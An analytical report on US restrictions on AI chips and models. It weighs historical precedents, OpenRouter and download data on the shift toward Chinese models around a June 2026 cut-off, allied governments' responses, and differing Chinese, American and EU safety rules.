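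Europe had no other supplier, because Russia's system had only a handful of working satellites left. EU ministers approved Galileo, a European system under civilian control, in March 2002. By then the United States had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal and had lobbied its allies against the project. Better access did not change Europe's decision, probably because Washington could still degrade the signal again. Hoffner cites Galileo as evidence that Europe was developing its space industry regardless of American export rules, and industrial ambition was part of the motive.

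Galileo began its first services only in December 2016. European users kept using GPS alongside it, because Europe and the United States had agreed in 2004 to make their civilian signals compatible. An ordinary phone now combines both. SWP (2026), a German research institute, still lists navigation among the areas where Europe relies heavily on the United States.

### What the cases predict for AI

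| Case | Did the supplier withhold its own product? | Was there a substitute? | How costly was switching? | Could buyers mix products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G | No, Washington asked others to refuse a Chinese one | Yes, from Europe and South Korea | High where operators already had Huawei equipment | Only with difficulty |
| Surveillance | Rarely, and by company choice | Yes, from many countries | Moderate | Yes, and many did |
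| Satellites | From China; others faced licences and delays | Yes, from Europe | Low for an operator ordering a new satellite | Yes, but American parts brought American rules with them |
| Armed drones | Yes, from most countries | Yes, from China and later Turkey | Moderate, mainly new training and weapons | Yes, within one air force |
| Encryption | Yes, the strong versions | Yes, including copies of American software | Low | Yes, if both ends used the same method |
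| Satellite navigation | Only full precision, and control | No, until Europe built one | Very high for Europe, almost nothing for users | Yes |
| AI chips | Yes, from some countries | Partly; Huawei's are scarce | High | Yes across data centres, with difficulty within one |
| AI models | Occasionally, for closed models | Yes for most uses, less so at the frontier | Low | Yes |

If chips follow the drone case, countries that Washington refuses will buy from China once China has enough to sell. Huawei does not have enough, so for now the likely result is unmet demand and hard bargaining. The satellite case suggests that slow licences can drive away even buyers who would eventually get approval, which is a risk in the five countries that the November 2026 rule added. It also suggests that American technology is hard to remove from a supply chain, and BIS already suspects that Huawei's chips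 depend on it. The 5G case suggests that countries with large stocks of Nvidia hardware will switch suppliers slowly, and the surveillance case suggests that governments will buy from both sides when they can. The encryption case offers little guidance because chips, unlike encryption software, can't be downloaded. Galileo suggests that a few rich allies will pay to develop their own chips even if Washington restores their access, and that this will take well over a decade.

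Encryption is the closest precedent for AI models. If models follow it, Washington will see little point in withholding a closed model once people can download an equally good one. They can't yet do that at the frontier, where Kimi K3 still trails the best American models in hacking, and nobody can copy a closed model the way the volunteers copied PGP. Judging by the drone case, customers who lose access to a frontier model will accept a weaker Chinese one if it does the job, then leave it when somebody offers a better one. As with Galileo, allied countries may publicly fund their own models and use them alongside American ones.

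Judging by the satellite case, some customers will add a second model merely because they fear losing the first, and the June 2026 letter gave them reason to fear that. Open-weight models are the obvious choice, though Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on them is more politically exposed than people assume. If a single American developer withholds a model, the surveillance case suggests that many of its customers will go to another American developer. Replacement costs slowed buyers down in the 5G case, but they are small for models. Usage of Chinese models should therefore rise within weeks of a broad American restriction, and much of the increase should disappear soon after the restriction ends.

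## Did users move to Chinese models when American ones were restricted?

Earlier export restrictions suggested that usage of Chinese models would rise within weeks of a broad American restriction and fall back soon after it ended. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 allows a rough test of this, because it led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone until 1 July. But Chinese models had already been gaining users for more than a year, including users who faced no restriction, so a rise in usage after the letter would suggest an effect only if it exceeded that trend.

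### What usage figures count

Nobody publishes figures for all use of AI models. Researchers mostly rely on three partial measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Website visits | People opening a chatbot in a browser | Phone apps, API use, models run privately |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Requests that developers send through one marketplace | Customers who buy directly from a developer or cloud company, chatbot subscriptions, models run privately |
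| Downloads from Hugging Face | Copies of open-weight models taken from the main public library | Closed models, other download sites, how much anyone uses a copy afterwards |

Website visits mostly reflect ordinary people using free chatbots and miss most business use. API use brought in roughly 28% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and about 85% of Anthropic's, according to *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026).

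OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. They can change model by editing a line of code, so they probably switch more readily than most AI customers. OpenRouter's main statistic also counts tokens rather than money. In June 2026, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). A company that spent half its budget on each would buy 93% of its tokens from DeepSeek. Models that use more tokens for the same work also get a larger share.

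Download counts can understate or overstate how much a model is used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any request for a model's files. A bank that downloads a model once and serves it to 10,000 employees adds one download to the count, while an automated software test that fetches the same model every night adds 365 a year.

None of the three measures shows how much people use models on their own servers. This is a serious gap, because a ministry that fears being cut off is the sort of user that would run a Chinese open-weight model privately. Scientific papers are a rough substitute, since researchers usually name the models they used. Among papers that used a single model family, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). However, researchers may choose models differently than ministries do.

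### Chatbot visits in 135 countries

Wang and Siler-Evans used estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb to track monthly visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services from April 2024 to August 2025. Visits rose from 2.4 billion to nearly 8.2 billion a month, and the American services received about 93% of visits in the final month.

Use of Chinese services jumped once, after DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Visits rose from 136 million in December to 763 million in February. The Chinese share of all visits rose from 3% to 13%, then fell to about 6% by August. These figures include visits from China, so the share elsewhere was lower. The share varied widely between countries. Over the first eight months of 2025, Chinese services had more than 10% of visits in 30 countries and more than 20% in 11.

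Wang and Siler-Evans considered three explanations for where people used Chinese models, and rejected all of them:

- **Price.** Chinese developers charged API customers between a sixth and a quarter of American prices. But all the main chatbots had free versions, and about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing.
- **Language.** Alibaba claimed support for 119 languages and DeepSeek for 102, against 111 for Google's Gemini and 15 for Claude. Chinese developers had largely caught up, though these are the companies' own claims and don't measure how well a model writes Swahili.
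- **Diplomacy.** Chinese embassies had issued 401 announcements about AI cooperation since 2015 and American ones 304. The researchers doubted that such announcements affect which chatbot an ordinary person opens.

The researchers concluded that quality had probably been the main obstacle to adopting Chinese models, since people in every country tried them once R1 came close to the American ones. They reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, but not very strictly. They compared what the two sides offered overall, without testing whether Chinese models did better in the particular countries that Chinese embassies had courted or where American models worked badly in the local language. They did find that poorer countries adopted Chinese models more, but the correlation with income per head was −0.25, so income accounts for only about 6% of the variation in adoption between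 countries.

### Did adoption follow the Diffusion Rule's tiers?

BIS published the Diffusion Rule a week before DeepSeek released R1. If the rule's middle tier pushed countries towards Chinese models, those countries should have shifted more than the favoured allies did. Wang and Siler-Evans did not test this, but their regional results allow a rough check.

The Chinese share of visits rose in all 135 countries, including the United States, where it went from 0.4% to 4.4%. The largest gains were in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America. Much of that area was in the middle tier, which fits the critics' claim. However, India and most of the EU's eastern members were also in the middle tier, and gains in South Asia and Europe were mostly small. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports minimal use of DeepSeek in Israel (middle tier) and South Korea (top tier), and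 attributes this to established alternatives that met local needs.

There was little reason to expect a match anyway, because the rule restricted chips and closed weights but not chatbots. The timing doesn't fit either, since the Chinese share of visits had already fallen from 13% to about 8% by May 2025, when the Trump administration abandoned the rule.

The better evidence for an effect of restriction comes from countries that have gone without American services for much longer. Microsoft put DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and noted that American services face restrictions in such places. People who can't easily get ChatGPT seem to use something else. But all three governments are also close to Beijing, and DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card, which matters where American sanctions block payments. A Chinese model can also do well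 in countries that Washington has not cut off. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek was two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions, citing its price and its promotion with partners such as Huawei.

### American companies moved too

The clearest evidence against restriction as the main cause comes from American companies, which could buy any publicly released American model until 12 June 2026. According to CNBC, as quoted by HumanProgress, Chinese models received 4.5% of the tokens these companies used on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. The share was above 30% in every week from 8 February 2026 and peaked at 46%. More than half of the rise therefore came at least four months before the June letter.

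Later figures are higher and hard to reconcile with CNBC's. Fortune (2026) gave a record of 58% by the middle of July, while eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cited 63% for the first week of that month. CNBC published its peak of 46% on 7 July. Either the share jumped within days or the outlets counted different things. The growth before June is the same either way.

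Price is the obvious explanation. Justin Summerville, a data specialist at OpenRouter, told CNBC that Chinese open models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones, according to Quartz (2026). The American start-up Lindy had been spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. In June it moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, called the move "a very, very simple business decision" in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Lindy moved in the same month as the cut-off, so an analyst looking only at traffic might have attributed the move to the letter. American developers also behaved as if price was the problem. By August OpenAI was cutting the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80%, and Anthropic was selling its new Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, according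 to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

However, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, found only a weak relationship between a model's price and its usage. But expensive models are usually better, so a comparison across models can hide how much customers care about price when two models are about equally good. The study also found that usage of open-weight models jumped when developers released strong new ones, and stayed up afterwards. Low prices probably started to matter once Chinese models were good enough for the work.

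Downloads support this account. American restrictions can hardly have affected them, because anyone could download American open-weight models throughout. Chinese models still overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models had passed the best American ones on public performance rankings in late 2024. People still downloaded good American models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super were downloaded at 17 to 20 times the benchmark rate for their size. Users seem to have chosen Chinese models because most of the good free models were Chinese.

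The shift looks much smaller outside OpenRouter. The finance company Ramp tracks its business customers' AI spending. Among customers that spent anything on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July (Fortune, 2026), though OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated.

### The June 2026 cut-off

A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions for some people and not others. The June letter is a poor one because it left no unaffected group for comparison. The restriction was also narrow. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its statement, reproduced by Willison (2026). Developers who lost Fable could go back to the Claude model they had used the week before.

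The remaining option is to compare the periods before and after the restrictions. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post, does this with OpenRouter's daily data. The last row below is the sum of the post's figures for the five Chinese developers it lists.

| Share of OpenRouter tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
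| OpenAI and Google together | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The blog post concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. That is doubtful, because GLM gained 6.7 percentage points while the other four Chinese developers together lost 8.5, so GLM may have mostly replaced other Chinese models. Anthropic's loss is also smaller when measured from the week before Fable came out, at 1.5 points instead of 3.1.

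These figures are rough. Developers missing from the table went from almost nothing to about 5% of tokens. If all of them were Chinese, the total Chinese share rose by about three points after the cut-off, and if none were, it fell by about two. The table's zeros for GLM are also wrong, since GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the traffic, according to the post's daily data. Correcting that would make any Chinese gain smaller.

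GLM's daily traffic jumped four days after Anthropic switched off its models on the evening of Friday 12 June. From Saturday to Monday, it was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, all below its usual level. It rose to 262 billion on Tuesday and 600 billion on Wednesday, then settled at about 330 billion a day for the rest of the month.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 at the same time. The model appeared on OpenRouter on 16 June, and the company published its weights the next day. It was cheap and scored close to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a well-known test of AI agents, so it would probably have attracted many users at any time. But much of the traffic on those first two days went to the older GLM-5.1. This could be because software automatically fell back on another model or because developers were trying out both, and the evidence in the blog post doesn't show which.

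The release and the cut-off may also have reinforced each other. Gordon reported that Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as an answer to models that "can suddenly become unavailable". News of the cut-off gave developers a reason to look for a substitute that week. Vercel, which hosts web applications, had not seen any other model catch on as fast in 2026. According to Xu's *Cheap and Capable*, a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting, GLM-5.2's daily token use there grew about 27-fold in its first full week, and its number of customers grew about 80-fold. That growth could reflect the cut-off, the model's quality or both.

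### After 1 July

Anthropic restored access on 1 July, but there is little sign of a move back to American models on OpenRouter. The share of American companies' tokens going to Chinese models fell from 63% in the first week of July to 58% by mid-July, if the two figures are comparable. But across all OpenRouter users, the leading Chinese models processed 61 trillion tokens in the second week of September and the leading American ones 22 trillion, according to Yicai Global. In the week to 22 November the figures were 111 trillion and 19 trillion. That was the 30th week in a row that Chinese models led, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), so their lead began around the start of May, six weeks before the letter.

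Neither half of the prediction from earlier export restrictions came true in these data. Chinese models as a group gained little or nothing in June, and they kept growing afterwards. The restriction may have been too short and too narrow to test the prediction, and a lot else had changed by July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave customers another American model in Fable's class, Willison noted, while Anthropic let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the American price cuts followed.

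American models have kept more of their market share where customers spend more. Software implementation is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending in November, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (Chen, 2026).

### Data that would isolate the effect of restriction

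OpenRouter could probably answer much of the June question from records it already has, which show the model, the time and the customer's billing country for each request. An analyst would compare customers who had used Fable 5 before the cut-off with similar customers who had not:

effect = (change in Chinese share among Fable users) − (change in Chinese share among the others)

Suppose Chinese models' share rose from 40% to 52% among Fable users and from 45% to 53% among the others. The estimated effect would be 12 − 8 = 4 percentage points. Both groups could use GLM-5.2, so the effect of its release would mostly cancel out, but not completely, because people who try a new Anthropic model in its first three days are also more likely to try a new Chinese one. The analyst could correct for that by checking how the same two groups reacted to earlier Chinese releases.

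Hourly data would also help, because customers lost Fable on Friday evening, before GLM-5.2 arrived on OpenRouter. If traffic to Chinese models as a whole rose more between those two events than over an ordinary weekend, the cut-off would be the most likely reason. The public daily figures cover only GLM, whose traffic did not rise.

Neither method would show how countries respond when the United States restricts some of them and not others. The November 2026 chip rule may eventually allow that comparison. For example, researchers could compare Malaysia and Thailand, which now need licences, with Vietnam and the Philippines, which the rule did not add to the list. They would need several years of data on whose chips each country's data centres install. To study models, they would also need cloud companies to disclose which open-weight models their customers run in each country, because a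 government that switches to a private copy of Qwen without announcing it leaves almost no trace in public data.

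## How have governments responded to restrictions on American AI?

Governments have complained about restrictions on American AI far more than they have acted on those complaints. A public protest commits a government to almost nothing, a signed declaration to slightly more, and a contract or budget to much more. Judging by what they have signed and bought, most governments have stayed with American technology and bargained for better terms. Many have also started national programmes or kept open the option of using Chinese technology.

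### India, the Emirates and Malaysia under the Diffusion Rule

European officials complained about the Diffusion Rule on the day of its release in January 2025 because they wanted more American chips. Two EU commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's digital minister objected to his country's place in the middle tier.

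India's response was more mixed, drawing on American, Chinese and domestic technology. On 30 January its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that a national programme had secured about 18,700 AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, and that India would develop its own large model. He also said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to keep users' data in the country. Two weeks later Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump promised a joint plan for American AI infrastructure in India. The rule probably caused little of this. India had approved the programme in March 2024, the chip order would have used less than half of the country's cap, and DeepSeek had released R1 only ten days before Vaishnaw's announcement.

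The United Arab Emirates moved closer to Washington. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, had begun removing Chinese hardware in 2023 to protect its access to American chips. In March 2025 the Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. On 15 May, two days after Washington abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the two countries announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return. The threat of restriction drove a buyer away from Chinese hardware, the opposite of what critics predict. But few middle-tier countries could offer Washington that much money. The Emirates also kept using Chinese models. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

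Malaysia has been the most open about hedging. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) reports that Malaysia's former trade minister described neutrality as including access to both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. In practice, Malaysia has often given way to Washington. It withdrew its Huawei chip announcement in May 2025, and that July it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, which US officials feared were reaching China. Despite this cooperation, Malaysia was one of the five countries that the November 2026 rule added to the licence list.

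### June 2026 and the summit at Evian

The letter that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France. President Emmanuel Macron called the American measure "strictly nationalist", according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026). He also warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She said the United States and the EU had to be strong partners in AI and that both gained if people and companies could safely use the best models, B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reported.

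At a working lunch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leaders to resist the temptation to fragment, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Anthropic stood to lose foreign customers if they fragmented. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) described the cut-off as another boost for Europe's campaign for technological sovereignty.

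Meanwhile, the allies sought an exemption. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that delegates discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the restricted models. They raised the idea mainly with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, around the opening dinner. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. A list of countries would have recreated something like the Diffusion Rule's top tier, while a list of companies would have looked more like Project Glasswing. The Europeans had a practical reason to ask, because no European bank had access to Mythos and the EU wanted to study what the model could do to banks' systems.

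In their joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, but the G7 has no formal powers. Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" on 26 June, but the organisations that regained access were American. The US government dropped the whole requirement four days later. Allied pressure may have helped, but American companies had also lost access to the models and could complain more effectively.

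The allies' anger also did not stop them from joining Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Ten more countries joined in the last full week of June, while the letter was still in force, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, lists Germany and the Netherlands among the new members. They had probably decided to join before the letter, but they could still have postponed the signing in protest.

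### What governments have paid for

Governments already had expensive plans for sovereign AI before June 2026. The EU announced its InvestAI programme in February 2025, with a target of €200 billion and plans for four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit began a £500 million investment phase in April 2026. The British government published a £1.1 billion hardware plan in June, including £750 million for a supercomputer due in 2030, but a plan of that size takes more than a few weeks to prepare, so work on it probably began before the cut-off. These budgets show that governments were worried about dependence well before the cut-off, but they don't measure the effect of the cut-off itself.

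Much of the money also goes to American companies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the think tank CNAS, which found that about 70% of sovereign AI projects had a foreign partner and that four-fifths of those partners were American. The Emirates and Japan accounted for more than two-thirds of the disclosed investment. CNAS concluded that a country that builds data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly moves its dependence to another layer of the American stack.

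Private investors in third countries are buying American hardware too. Wong and colleagues describe a campus on the Indonesian island of Batam that is due to run 170,000 Nvidia chips from early 2027. An Australian company will operate it, a Singaporean company is helping to develop it, and Indonesia supplies the land and power. The November rule may complicate the project, since Indonesia is now on the licence list and the exemption for American-owned buyers would not cover an Australian operator.

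### Why full sovereignty is out of reach for most states

Woodward and Rogoyski argued in August 2026 that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on course to train its own frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol at the centre of Britain's public computing programme, draws about five megawatts. A state would also need researchers whom the leading companies pay very highly, and practical knowledge that it can't simply buy.

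Matching an existing AI model gets cheaper over time because better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Meanwhile, the cost of a leading training run has grown by 2.4 to 3.5 times a year. If a frontier run costs $500 million today and these trends continue, in two years a state could match today's model for about $63 million, even without cheaper hardware, but a frontier run would cost between $2.9 billion and $6.1 billion. A determined government can therefore eventually afford to match today's model, but it will fall further behind the frontier if its budget stays the same.

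They think an old model is often good enough. Sorting security alerts and reviewing code, for example, don't usually require a frontier model. They advise states to buy the kinds of control they can afford.

| What the state controls | What it pays for | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestic hardware that runs open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
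| National models | Adapting open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Evaluation and skills | People who can test, adapt and operate AI systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Data and governance | Legal power over data and audits of AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work |

Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate standing guarantees, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They suggest that small states could pool their money, as European countries do for supercomputers. They advise organisations that run critical systems to have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback and practise switching to it. Since the paper counts only the United States and China as producers, a bank that followed this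 advice literally would have an American and a Chinese supplier.

Governments that fall back on open-weight models still need hardware, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. In July 2026, the US government was also reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, and two groups of technology companies publicly argued for keeping open models available. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store copies of the weights and own the hardware to run them, because someone could shut down a hosting service as easily as an API.

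The paper's cost figures are rough, as it acknowledges, and some come from consultants' websites. It also generalises from one withdrawal that lasted less than three weeks. But its argument against training at the frontier would hold even if the figures were far off. Its argument about diplomacy is weaker, because Washington could promise an ally continued access and break the promise in an emergency. The same worry led Europe to build Galileo.

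### Few signs of switching

Outside heavily sanctioned countries such as Russia, there is no well-known case of a government replacing American AI with Chinese AI because Washington restricted it. Malaysia's withdrawn Huawei announcement came closest. Woodward and Rogoyski compare six national programmes, in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, the EU, India, Japan and Kenya, and none of the six is an example of such a switch. Some governments may have switched without announcing it.

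Singapore replaced an American model with a Chinese one because it wanted a model that handled Southeast Asian languages well, not because it had lost access to Meta's models. Its national AI programme had built earlier versions of SEA-LION, a model for those languages, on open-weight models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. The following month Singapore became a founding member of Pax Silica, so its choice of model was evidently compatible with its ties to Washington.

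### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, described it at the Hudson Institute in January 2026 as an economic security coalition. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The two initiatives overlap in subject but offer members different things.

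| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | December 2025, with seven countries | July 2026, with 29 countries |
| Size in August 2026 | 25 | 38 |
| Form | Declaration with joint projects | Intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai |
| Stated purpose | Secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure | International cooperation on AI and its governance |
| Some members | Britain, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Australia, Germany, India, the Emirates, Argentina | Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania |
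| In both | Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan |

A further Pax Silica statement, on "AI opportunity", has 35 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). They commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. In November, India, the United States and eight other countries also signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

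Pax Silica membership has not protected access to American AI. Britain, Japan and the other foreign founders lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else, and Singapore went onto the licence list in November. Most of the coalition's projects are small by industry standards. Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) mentions $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama, which would buy less than 2% of a 100,000-GPU cluster. Joining can also be unpopular at home, as in Manila, where protesters marched against Pax Silica in August.

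WAICO's benefits are still mostly promises. China has offered 5,000 AI training places to developing countries, according to state media, and help with technology exports between members. Several of the founders, including Russia, Belarus and Cuba, had little access to American AI to lose. Vietnam had been wary of Huawei over 5G, but it joined on 31 July, the same day as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University (2026). Joining does not oblige Vietnam to stop using American products, so its decision looks like hedging. The June letter can't be the reason WAICO was created, because China had proposed the organisation eleven months earlier.

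Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO in August. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) notes that it was the first Central Asian country in Pax Silica. Wong and colleagues write that Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand have stayed out of Pax Silica, although they have close ties to both American and Chinese technology companies.

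Washington at first tolerated overlapping memberships. Helberg said in January that he did not want a "purity test" for members. By August the State Department had drafted a letter warning that the Pax Silica declaration "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The draft did not mention China. TNW's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the letter was meant for the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement and had not been sent. Radio Azattyk's *Pax Silica или WAICO* says Kazakhstan has reportedly faced pressure to choose. If Washington makes membership exclusive, governments that now hedge would have to give up one side's benefits, and American pressure could create some of the division that Pax Silica's members hoped to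 avoid.

### Do erratic controls help China?

The Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, argued in July 2026 that ad hoc controls on American models could help China. Drawing on its work, Woodward and Rogoyski say that unexplained letters push users towards rival suppliers. "Coercion invites exit," they write, "and repeated coercion accelerates it." CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, adds that Washington's rapid changes of policy could make China look like the steadier partner. On this view, unpredictability does as much damage as the restriction itself, because companies can't plan for a letter that arrives without warning the way they can for a published cap.

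Governments' behaviour so far better fits the opposite view, that America's technical lead and security ties keep countries on its technology even when they are angry at its restrictions. Germany joined the American-led Pax Silica during the cut-off. The only two Southeast Asian members by September were Singapore and the Philippines, both longtime American security partners. Countries under American protection were also more likely to turn away from Huawei's 5G equipment. Access to Chinese AI is not fully predictable either, since China spent the second half of 2026 drafting limits on AI exports.

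But a country that stays because it has no alternative may leave when it gets one. No government could have replaced a large Nvidia order with Huawei chips in 2025 or 2026, so the fact that none did is weak evidence of loyalty. Chinese models were available, and governments such as Singapore's and the Emirates' used them without leaving the American camp. The Peterson Institute's argument would look much stronger if Huawei began exporting chips in volume and countries waiting for American licences were among the first to buy them.

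## Do American and Chinese AI come with different safety norms?

Binding Chinese rules mostly concern what public chatbots tell people, while American state laws concern disasters that the most capable models might cause. But hardly any of these rules apply when a ministry in a third country runs a model on its own servers. On some safety tests, American models also differ from each other more than they differ from Chinese ones.

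### What the law covers

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a category that in practice includes any general chatbot, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

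A 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a similar national standard, describes the assessment. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and at most 5% of a sample it should answer, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail. Many of the forbidden topics are political. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* quotes the 2023 rules as requiring output to "uphold core socialist values" and banning anything "harming the nation's image".

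These duties have limits. A Chinese bank that uses a model only for its own staff does not have to file it, and neither does a developer that serves only foreigners. The rules also contain little about biological weapons or people losing control of AI. A governance framework that Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025 covers both, but it isn't binding.

In the United States, Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026, so the main legal duties come from states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The act defines catastrophic risk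 as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. California has no equivalent of China's 95% pass mark, so a developer can comply by publishing and following an undemanding framework.

The European Union's AI Act applies to both American and Chinese companies. Since August 2025, any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it and summarise its training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the developer must normally also test for and reduce systemic risks. Free open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, but not from the duties on systemic risk. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. It will probably find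 it easier to fine a company that sells subscriptions in Europe than one whose weights Europeans download for free.

### What companies have promised

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, announced that the signatories would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. The companies also promised to be open about how they manage those risks.

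Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign the safety commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested. By February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also listed two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

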